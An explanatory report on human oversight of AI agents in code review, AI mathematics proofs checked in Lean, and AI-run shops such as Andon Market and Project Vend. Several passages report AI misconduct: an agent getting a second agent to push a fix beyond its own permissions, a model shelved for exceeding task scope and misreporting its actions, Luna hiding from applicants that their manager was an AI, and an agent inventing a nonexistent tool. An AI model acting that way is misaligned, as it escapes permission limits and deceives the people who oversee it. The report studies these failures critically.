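Records of what people do with agents' code are a better test of the claim, and early figures from public software projects seemed to count against it. *Who Finishes the Job* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests in a 2025 collection had no record of human review. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' changes that projects accepted without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human changes. Projects that skipped some reviews skipped them much more often for changes to tests (69%) than for bug fixes (25%), which suggests that they were saving their attention for riskier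 work.

Some evidence suggests that people review agents' code carefully, although a recorded review may be no more than a glance. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites research in which projects accepted most of Claude Code's pull requests, nearly half of them only after a person had revised the code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development* (2026) found that changes from four of five agents drew more comments than human ones, although projects merged them faster. Smaller and simpler changes could explain the speed. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises research showing that projects also reject agents' work more often than people's.

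Time to merge is a poor measure of the effort of checking because much of it is waiting. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of 37,623 agent pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, found that Claude Code's pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review. The effort of checking depends on how many minutes the person then spent reading, and figures for that are much harder to find.

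In that study, developers later reversed 6.1% of the changes written by OpenAI's agent Codex, about half the rate for human changes, though results differed between agents. Overall, agents' code was less likely than human code to contain patterns that often indicate a security weakness. So people could stop supervising each step without the code becoming obviously worse, at least in projects that still reviewed much of it. However, *Who Finishes the Job* cites a finding that 22.7% of the agent-introduced issues detected by automatic analysis were still in the latest version of the code.

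### Who reviews the code that agents write

Inside companies, the volume of code has put more pressure on reviewers. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) explains that review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. An agent can now write a thousand lines in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph. In a survey of 377 engineers and managers, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

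Anthropic's response changed quickly during 2026. In March it released a team of AI agents that look for bugs in each pull request. On Reddit, the company's account, u/ClaudeOfficial, put the cost of a review at $15 to $25, the cost of 9 to 15 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, and said that approving a change was "still a human call". By October, some changes no longer needed human approval. A classifier now rates each change's risk and sets how many people must approve it, according to the blogger paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*. The number ranges from none for a documentation change to two for a high-risk change, according to claudenews (2026), in *When code review starts looking like test infrastructure*.

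*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang and two colleagues, 2026) says the team aims to minimise human review time without increasing the number of reversals or incidents. This is close to the cost inequality, with verification as the term to reduce. Other organisations are also reducing human review. Meta automatically accepts low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

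The published results are encouraging but incomplete. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code, and paddo reports that the number of merged changes more than doubled from June to September while the share the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. If the number exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would still have reversed 20% more changes in total. Better models or a larger proportion of easy changes could also have lowered the share, which leaves out faults that nobody has noticed.

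All the AI reviewers in this process are Claude, so they may miss the same things as the Claude that wrote the code. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, argues in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that reviewers with separate, narrow jobs do not share blind spots. The evidence on correlated errors between language models makes that doubtful, and paddo's own records are further evidence against it. In 29 of the 51 cases where a different model reviewed a change that Claude had passed, it found a serious bug. These are one developer's logs, and paddo may have sought a second opinion mostly on difficult changes, but even a much lower rate would justify using a second model for important code.

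People still check a sample of the automatic approvals, paying more attention to the risky ones, and some parts of Anthropic's code always require human approval. According to Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, experts also still handle legal risk and security-sensitive code, and designers handle questions of taste. Clinton says new AI reviewers start on probation, during which people approve their comments and the security team tries to slip malicious changes past them.

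It is less clear how well people understand the code they are responsible for. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody has a complete mental picture of the program. It also describes one pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, which no person could have followed as it happened. Only 26% of respondents in the survey that Kerner reports were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. People who do not understand a program can still reverse a bad change, but they may struggle to recognise one that passes its tests and does the wrong thing.

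Shi and DiFranzo's claim therefore holds if "checking" includes checking by machines. People have moved some of their checking to the plan and the finished code, and they no longer check some low-risk changes. The specialist-work account predicted that human checking would shrink where errors do little harm or are easy to detect, and Anthropic uses risk tiers to try to identify those cases.

### When an agent goes beyond its task

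All this assumes that an agent keeps to its task, but an instruction cannot stop it from doing something else. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that investigated faults. It could read the records of running systems, write documents and post messages, but it could not change the code. After a model upgrade, it contacted another Claude agent on its own initiative and asked it to push through a fix. A human review caught the attempt. Each agent had limited permissions, but the first could use the second's indirectly by sending it messages. Clinton concluded that a company should draw boundaries "around access and actions, not around a model's instructions".

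In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and the other on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Yet people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). In Bradshaw and colleagues' terms, it was apparently more self-sufficient but also took more self-direction than anyone had given it.

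This is a serious objection to any account in which people control a system simply by setting its goal. The poor reporting makes the problem worse, because an inaccurate report from the agent can mislead people about the actions they most need to see if they inspect the work afterwards instead of watching each step. A log kept by separate software is safer evidence than the agent's own summary.

One reply is that withholding the model was itself oversight. OpenAI monitored the model in tests and used its authority to stop it before any customer could rely on it. The company also gave up whatever the launch would have earned, so it did not put greater independence above all other concerns.

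The reply shows that people could still overrule the system, but it is an admission that the task had not contained the system. It also depends on tests that bring out the bad behaviour and on a company willing to act on the results. A customer has neither OpenAI's tests nor its power to withhold a model from everyone, but can restrict the agent's access, keep independent records and require a person's approval before the few irreversible actions.

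## AI that proves theorems: who picks the problem and who checks the proof

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, whereas automated tests check a program only in the cases somebody thought to try. Mathematics is also where AI has come closest to replacing specialists entirely. According to *Open No More*, by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026 that solve 372 major open problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a writer called djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025.

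### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Three weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that an internal model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is a list of conditions, each involving three on-off switches, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". The task is to find out whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. With *n* switches there are 2ⁿ settings, so each extra switch doubles the work of trying them all.

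In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that there is a fixed number *c* above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with *n* variables needs time at least 2ᶜⁿ. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume this hypothesis or a stronger version of it, often to show that some other problem is hard too.

The new algorithms take time of about 2 to the power *n* × *f(n)*, where *f(n)* is at most a constant times log log *n* / √(log *n*). As *n* grows, *f(n)* shrinks towards zero and falls below any fixed *c*, so the hypothesis is false. But it shrinks so slowly that, if the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, *f(n)* is still 0.97 for a million switches and 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ switches, which is more than any computer could store. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow (2026) predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical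 3-SAT programs already use.

### Who did each part of the work

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Pose the question | Impagliazzo and Paturi, in 1999 | The same |
| Find the algorithm | An internal Claude model | An internal model |
| Check the steps of the proof | Lean, a proof-checking program | Lean, for a slightly weaker result |
| Compare the Lean theorem with the paper | AI models | Nobody named |
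| Write the paper | Researchers working with Claude | A team that spent ten days on a rewrite |
| Examine the paper from outside | Nobody appointed | Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams |

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that the model found the core algorithm on 16 October with "no human input", using 14 million output tokens, or roughly ten million words. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Hexagon, the website that hosts the paper, labels the text as primarily AI-generated and lists human understanding as "some parts".

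"No human input" describes the search. Anthropic doesn't say who gave the model the problem, though picking a famous 27-year-old hypothesis takes little insight. OpenAI explained in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) that it tests its models on open research problems during development. Fortnow reports that OpenAI's model solved under 10% of the problems it was given for the October release. If so, the 372 solved problems came from a list of more than 3,700. A list that long leaves little room to consider each problem, so mathematicians had already done most of the choosing by posing the problems and continuing to write about them.

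Trying so many problems makes sense because each attempt is cheap. OpenAI said the tokens for its ten August results cost roughly $2,000 in total, or $200 each. That figure apparently leaves out failed attempts. If failures cost as much as successes and nine in ten attempts fail, a solved problem costs about $2,000, still less than a mathematician's monthly pay. People also prepared the August manuscripts with the model, and OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness.

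Human direction was more visible in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that a smooth fluid can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. The Next Web reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, and Quanta Magazine describes them as autonomous agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge, gave an account of how OpenAI came to start on this one. OpenAI denies his account. Their dispute suggests that the choice of problem was valuable here, although machines did most of the proving.

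Human specialists had tried and failed to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, from the theory of quantum computing. It implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein had announced a proof but withdrew it after a colleague found what looked like a fatal flaw in one step. The Quantum Insider reported that a system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence found a proof in November 2026, on the third day of a run. Lean accepted the proof, and Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through it and understood it.

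Experts have taken longer to check the 3-SAT result. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams had not published a report by late November and proposed a virtual meeting before the end of the year. For this result, the human stages took far longer than the ten days between discovery and announcement.

### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small part of it, the kernel, checks that every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier results.

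To state the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the file first defines an even number as one that equals 2*k* for some whole number *k*. Given two even numbers, 2*k* and 2*m*, the proof must supply a whole number whose double is their sum. It supplies *k* + *m*, and the kernel confirms that 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*). If the proof supplied *k* × *m* instead, the kernel would reject it.

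The kernel checks a proof the same way whether it came from a professor or from a model that made a thousand guesses. A persuasive explanation cannot make it accept a wrong step. It therefore doesn't miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the proof, whereas a second language model reviewing code might. Anyone with a computer can repeat the check.

Translating a proof into Lean used to be the slow part of checking it, and AI now does this too. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify the Navier-Stokes proof in a further 17 hours. Once a proof is in Lean, the verification cost in the cost inequality falls almost to zero, and so does the expected loss from errors in it.

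Human checking has a worse record than machine checking. László Babai's algorithm for comparing networks stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error in its analysis, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Machines are cheaper and more reliable than specialists for the narrow job of confirming that a proof establishes a stated theorem.

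### Is it the intended theorem?

Lean can't check whether the theorem in the file is the one people care about. Suppose someone mistakenly defined an even number as one that equals *k*, instead of 2*k*, for some whole number *k*. Every whole number would count as even, and Lean would accept a proof that the sum of two "even" numbers is "even", although the theorem would not be about evenness.

For 3-SAT, the definition of running time needs the most care. If it allowed unlimited arithmetic in a single step, a proof that 3-SAT has a fast algorithm would be correct but would not refute the hypothesis. Both companies' Lean proofs measured time on a theoretical machine, while their papers gave times for a model of an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, pointed out on 26 October that the link between the two was informal. According to Novaknown, he had reported Lean checks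 that supplied the link by 6 November, although some connecting steps were still in prose. Claude agents wrote the connecting proofs.

A paper and its Lean proof can also establish different results. OpenAI's Lean theorem has (log log *n*)² where the paper has log log *n*, which makes the proven running time slightly longer. The Lean theorem still refutes the hypothesis, but someone had to know enough to recognize that.

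Anthropic used AI models to compare its Lean proof with its paper, and other instances of the models that wrote the Lean proof reviewed it. The comparison could therefore miss an error that these models tend to share, even though such an error could not remain in the proof. The comparison is a much smaller job than checking the whole argument, because Anthropic kept the file with the formal statement short for human readers. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, has since read both companies' formal statements but did not compare them with the papers.

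Simpler proofs have given specialists another way to check the result, since someone who can follow one from start to finish does not need to trust a translation into Lean. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), another post by Fortnow, recommends starting with an exposition by Ryan O'Donnell. O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a follow-up proof within days, aiming for simplicity over the best possible running time. A month after the announcements, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described an even simpler refutation.

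### Understanding the proof and using it

A person can check a proof without understanding it. As a new graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours on a manuscript by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had verified every step. His adviser then asked for the intuition behind it. "I had nothing," Fortnow recalls in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). He only really understood the result years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof.

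In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its manuscripts a form of "raw research data". It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to make sense of them. The three examiners of the 3-SAT paper took no payment. Some mathematicians resent this arrangement. In *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, tasmin complains that people post important counterexamples on social media without intending to write a paper, which leaves the remaining work to the mathematical community. Like the firefighters who deal with stalled robotaxis, these mathematicians do work that the company doesn't pay for.

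A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows what the work involves. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It says that a polynomial map can be undone by another polynomial map if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere.

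On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional map that is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that he credited Akhil Mathew with raising the question and Claude Fable, an AI model, with work that led to the answer. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the map on the day of the announcement in Isabelle, a proof checker separate from Lean.

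The mathematician Terence Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new, the next day. He restates the conjecture concretely and explains that its condition on the determinant means the map can be undone near every point, so the open question was whether it can be undone as a whole. He notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it, so the interesting question was where it came from. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen found simple properties that explain which combinations of variables appear in the map, but they could not explain their coefficients.

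Explanations like these help people reuse the ideas in a result, but don't make the result more certain. In May 2026, OpenAI's model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. Researchers then wrote at least five papers that built on the disproof, including one showing that the sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers. Another of these papers assumes the stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the October refutation also disproved. That paper's conclusion may still be true, as Fortnow says of such results in general, but it now needs another argument.

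### What happens to the mathematicians

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026). About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before OpenAI's 6 October release, so the share might be higher now. However, worried people may have been more likely to respond, and those who said their chance of staying had fallen may not actually leave.

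Washington University in St. Louis' *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* distinguishes the threat to mathematicians' careers from the threat to their function, which includes refusing to accept plausible claims without proof. AI could cut university posts while making that function more important. Similarly, on the specialist-work account, demand for people who can produce proofs will fall before demand for people who can judge them.

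Some departments may start hiring for judgement. Fortnow (2026) argues in *How Will We Judge?* that AI makes papers easier to produce, so a hiring committee learns less about a candidate by counting them. He recommends a statement by a group of theorists, who propose considering at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and testing more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them, perhaps in a blackboard talk. Etingof (2026), a mathematician at MIT, similarly advises beginners to keep up with the mathematics in anything they discuss with an AI.

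But people usually learn to judge proofs by struggling to write them. If many young mathematicians leave, or stay but let AI write the proofs, fewer people will be able to tell whether a formal definition is the right one. Catalini and colleagues predict this loss of training for junior jobs in general. In mathematics, it would happen just as more results need a reader.

### Can a machine choose the problem?

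Choosing a research problem also takes skill. A supervisor draws on years of experience to find a doctoral student a question that is neither hopeless nor trivial, and the specialist-work account does not explain why a machine could never do the same. If machines did, people would decide only whether to spend money on mathematics at all.

AI has already reduced the need for one part of this skill, predicting which problems are within reach. When an attempt costs a few hundred dollars, a laboratory can simply try thousands of known problems. Software could also rank problems by how often papers mention them, as djbinder did. But that method depends on the judgement of the people who wrote the papers, and it can't rank questions that nobody has asked.

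Programs have generated new research questions for decades. In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti generated conjectures about networks of points and lines, and mathematicians tried to prove or refute them. This reversed the present arrangement, although Fajtlowicz had written the program's rules for discarding dull conjectures. *The AI Scientist* (2024), from the company Sakana AI, described a system that proposes research ideas in machine learning, scores them for interest and novelty, runs the experiments and writes the paper. People gave it the starting code for each area, which largely determined the research questions it could generate.

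The AI companies have described a gradual shift in who chooses the problems. In its account of how researchers used GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that "Scientists set the agenda" by defining questions and choosing methods. In January, OpenAI (2026) said AI was already helping to address several bottlenecks, including deciding which future experiments are most promising. In February, Anthropic (2026) argued that AI evaluation would have to move from solving problems to generating questions about which problems to solve.

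These are general descriptions from companies that sell the models, and they don't include who made any particular decision. The laboratories have published even less about who sets their own research directions. The closest thing to a measurement is Anthropic's study of coding sessions, which found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions. That study covers users' programming tasks, not the company's research agenda.

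This division of work may not last. In 2022, Fortnow thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs and verifying them. Less than five years later, AI was finding proofs itself, and he has given up predicting what it will prove next. He still believes that P versus NP, the most famous question in his field, needs techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

If a company told a model to find something worth proving, it would still be tasking the model, but much more loosely than if it had named a theorem. The model would choose the mathematics, and the company would control only the budget and the use of the results. The company would also lose its easy test of success, because Lean can check that a proof is correct but not that the theorem was worth the money spent on proving it.

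### Work that no program can check

The success of AI in mathematics carries over best to tasks where a machine can test the whole answer, such as making a timetable that satisfies a list of constraints or writing a program that meets a formal specification. People still have to get the constraints or the specification right, just as they have to get the definitions right in Lean.

It carries over less well even to other parts of a mathematician's job. OpenAI's first version of the 3-SAT paper was "completely unreadable", according to a report in Science that Novaknown cites, so a team spent ten days rewriting it. Finding the algorithm was surely harder than explaining it clearly. The two abilities may have developed unevenly because a developer can use a proof checker to reward a model automatically for correct proofs, but no comparably reliable program measures whether a reader will understand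 an explanation.

The gap varies between models. Fortnow finds that Claude writes proofs up better than OpenAI's unreleased model, although it may not be as good at proving theorems. He adds that people's early drafts are also often hard to read. The evidence therefore shows that solving famous problems is a poor guide to how well a model will do work that is hard to check, not that AI is bad at such work. It also shows that people may need to read the output for longer.

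Outside mathematics, people often find out late, or never, whether work was good. A shop manager who sets a price too high discovers the mistake only from weeks of sales, and even then cannot know exactly what a different price would have earned.

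## Shops without cashiers and a shop without a human manager

Companies have tried to automate two jobs in shops, the cashier's and the manager's. Amazon built a system that uses cameras to do the cashier's job of recording what each customer takes and collecting the money. A start-up called Andon Labs has given an AI agent the manager's job of choosing the stock, prices and staff. The manager's choices are much harder to check than the cashier's work, which anyone can check by comparing the receipt with the bag.

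### How Just Walk Out charges a customer

Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets people leave a shop without stopping at a till. Shoppers scan in to their Amazon accounts, pick up what they want and leave, and are charged automatically, according to *Amazon denies ‘Just Walk Out’ tech relies on humans watching on CCTV*, from the trade site Telecoms.com. Cameras, sensors and software that interprets images detect when an item leaves a shelf. The system also has to work out who took the item, which is harder when two people reach for the same shelf or somebody puts an item back in the wrong place.

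People check some of the purchases made through Amazon's Just Walk Out system. In May 2023, the technology news site The Information reported that in mid-2022 a team of over 1,000 Amazon workers in India was labelling images and video to train the system and double-checking some transactions. The story drew little notice until it spread online in April 2024, according to The Information's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature*. The number of reviews caught people's attention. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-2022, while Amazon's target was 20 to 50.

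Amazon called the 2024 reports "erroneous". According to The Verge Today, it said the workers annotate real and AI-generated shopping data to improve the system, and an Amazon vice president, Dilip Kumar, wrote that human reviewers are common wherever an AI system needs to be accurate. But Amazon had already acknowledged to The Information that the same workers validate some transactions. Its denial is most convincing as a response to the claim that 1,000 people watched shoppers live, which the original story had not made. Amazon doesn't appear to have published a review rate.

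Reviewing shopping trips is much cheaper to organise than helping robotaxis. A receipt can arrive an hour late, so reviewers can work steadily through a queue, whereas Waymo has to pay people to wait until a car needs help.

Low wages make remote review cheaper still. Suppose a cashier costs $20 an hour and a reviewer abroad costs $4, and that each spends two minutes on a sale. The cashier costs 67 cents per sale. A reviewer who handled every sale would cost 13 cents, and one who handled 700 in 1,000 would cost an average of 9 cents. In this example, nearly all the saving on labour comes from moving the work to another country rather than from the software. A firm can therefore satisfy the cost inequality without automating much, so evidence that a service is cheap doesn't show that a machine is doing the specialist's work. Showing that also requires the intervention rate.

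In 2024 Amazon began replacing Just Walk Out in its larger US grocery shops with Dash Carts, trolleys that show a running total. Amazon executive Tony Hoggett explained that people buying many items did not know what they had spent until a receipt arrived by email. The number of reviews may also have mattered, since *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* reports that Amazon had not improved the system as quickly as it expected. In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh shops, though it continued to supply Just Walk Out to other retailers. The closures are weak evidence about the technology, because a grocery chain can fail for many reasons unrelated to its tills.

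### Training, exceptions and hidden labour

The shopping app Nate promised to complete a purchase on any online shop with one tap. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. They allege that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI made the purchases without human help except in unusual cases. According to the indictment, the automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines typed in the orders.

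People can do three different jobs behind an automated service, although headlines about "fake AI" tend to group Nate and Just Walk Out together. One way to tell the jobs apart is to ask what would happen if the people doing them stopped working.

| What people do | Example | If they stopped work tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Train the system | Labelling video of shoppers | The service would run as before but stop improving |
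| Handle exceptions | Checking an unclear purchase, or remote assistance for a robotaxi | Ordinary cases would go through, and unclear ones would wait or go wrong |
| Secretly do the task | Typing in Nate's orders, as prosecutors allege | The service would stop |

One worker can do the first two jobs at once, because a corrected receipt is also a training example. Amazon could therefore accurately call its reviewers annotators while also relying on them to get the bills right. At 700 reviews per 1,000 sales, reviews were too frequent to be called exceptions. Some may only have confirmed the system's prediction, so a review doesn't necessarily indicate an error.

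A company might also start by having people do all the work, so that it can collect examples to train a machine. That isn't fraud if customers and investors know about it. Prosecutors charged Saniger over what he told investors, and they wouldn't have had that case if he had described Nate as a call centre that hoped to automate its work.

### What Luna decides at Andon Market

Andon Labs says it is building "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" (*Andon Labs*, a page on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator). It lets AI agents run small businesses to find out how they fail. It signed a three-year lease for Andon Market, a shop on Union Street in San Francisco, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card, internet access and an instruction to make a profit. The shop opened in April 2026.

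Luna, which runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models, made most of the decisions a shop's founder would make. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna designed the brand, commissioned a muralist, advertised the jobs and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after one call of 5 to 15 minutes. It works through email, a phone line and security cameras.

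| Matter | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Profit as the aim | Andon Labs |
| Premises and starting budget | Andon Labs |
| Concept, brand and mural | Luna |
| Stock, suppliers, prices and opening hours | Luna |
| Whom to hire, and when they work | Luna |
| Employment contracts and guaranteed pay | Andon Labs |
| When to step in | Andon Labs |

The lab legally employs everyone who works in the shop. When it launched the shop, it wrote, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," though it added "For now," as Fortune (2026) notes.

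Luna made some poor decisions. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put 999 of them on sale. It chose a painter based in Afghanistan for the shopfront, apparently because of a drop-down menu. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and had to email every employee to ask somebody to come in. It also left out of the job advertisement that the manager was an AI, on the grounds that saying so would deter good applicants. This omission was more serious than the other mistakes because applicants had an obvious interest in knowing.

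### The first dismissal

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee, the first firing by an AI boss that the company knew of. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that under Luna's staff handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. If the late arrivals were spread evenly, the third came at about the fourth shift.

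Luna had lost track of the handbook, and for months it gave informal warnings and arranged extra training but took no action under the contract. Besides the worker's lateness, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes a snack run on the company card, which the worker made after Luna had approved it and then forbidden it. On another occasion Luna told the worker to "STOP" because nobody else was watching the shop.

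Staff at the lab eventually stepped in. They asked Luna to make "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and then to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit", and told it that the worker had already received warnings. Luna first recommended a formal written warning, and recommended dismissal only after more prompting, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. Lab staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised delivering the news in a conversation, which meant that a human had to do it, as Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) explains.

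So Luna wrote the rule and made the recommendation, while people noticed that something had to be done, supplied part of the evidence, rejected the milder answer, approved the result and delivered the news. On this decision Luna was closer to a personnel adviser than to a manager, because a manager's job includes noticing that the shop is shut when it should be open.

The lab's question was also leading. Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other models and found that the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones were more hesitant. If the replay included the lab's prompts, it shows how models respond to a manager who seems to want an employee dismissed. A better test would be to ask the same question about a punctual employee. Another would be to omit the question and see whether any model acted on its own.

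Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said that a human manager would have fired this person much earlier. He may be right, which suggests that Luna's main faults here were weak memory and too much patience, though these are still concerning. Luna also rushed to replace the worker, recommending a candidate who had already missed an interview and may have been under-qualified. Petersson worries that developers are training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly.

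### Does Luna act without a prompt?

The Next Web concluded from the dismissal that "every decision of consequence so far has followed a human prompt". But *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name from the shop's second week, reports that Luna had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, agreed to sell artists' work on consignment and changed staff schedules that week. The post adds, "No human approved those decisions first." Luna took problems such as a broken checkout tool to "the Board", meaning people at the lab.

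Both could be true if tinned fish is inconsequential, but hiring people matters, and The Next Web's own article describes Luna interviewing and choosing the staff. The claim is too strong unless the original instruction to open a shop counts as the prompt for everything that followed.

Luna's account is a language model's description of its own independence, and models are unreliable on that subject. In 2025 another Andon Labs agent, running on GPT-5, falsely insisted that it had a program for filling Amazon shopping carts, and invented a name and a list of inputs for it. Luna's post was also a reply to sceptics on a web forum who had asked for logs showing which decisions were human and which were Luna's, but it gave examples instead of logs. Andon Labs could publish a record kept by separate software, which would resolve most of these doubts.

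Employees' accounts suggest that many of Luna's decisions have little effect. One employee told Pirate Wires that Luna was "a damn near non-entity". Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the clerk Felix Carson told IEEE Spectrum it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. When Luna asks him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignores it to avoid leaving the sales floor empty. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. Carson still calls Luna a decent manager and likes its flexibility about time off.

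### Project Vend and the help behind it

Andon Labs had started with a much smaller shop. In early 2025 it worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a fridge and some baskets of snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to the instructions, printed in part in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model was to generate profits, would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and could pay an hourly fee for human labour to restock. Claudius chose the products and set the prices. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and, without revealing this to the model, acted as the wholesaler.

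The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time directed customers' payments to an account that didn't exist. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, it agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but offered them again within days. Anthropic said it would not have hired Claudius. It added that an AI manager need not be perfect to be adopted, only competitive with people at a lower cost in some cases, which is the economic half of the specialist-work account.

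By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in various offices, with total sales of just over $14,000. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention from the Andon Labs team", according to *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. Staff could read almost every conversation with customers because there were so few machines, and they used other AI models to monitor the rest of the agents' activity. They checked outgoing email and stopped a message in which an agent tried to license algorithms from MIT for a vending business.

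The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), went better, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. It introduced newer models, a customer database, a display of what each item had cost, and additional shops in New York and London. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them.

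Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. The boss's errors were therefore correlated with those of the agent it supervised.

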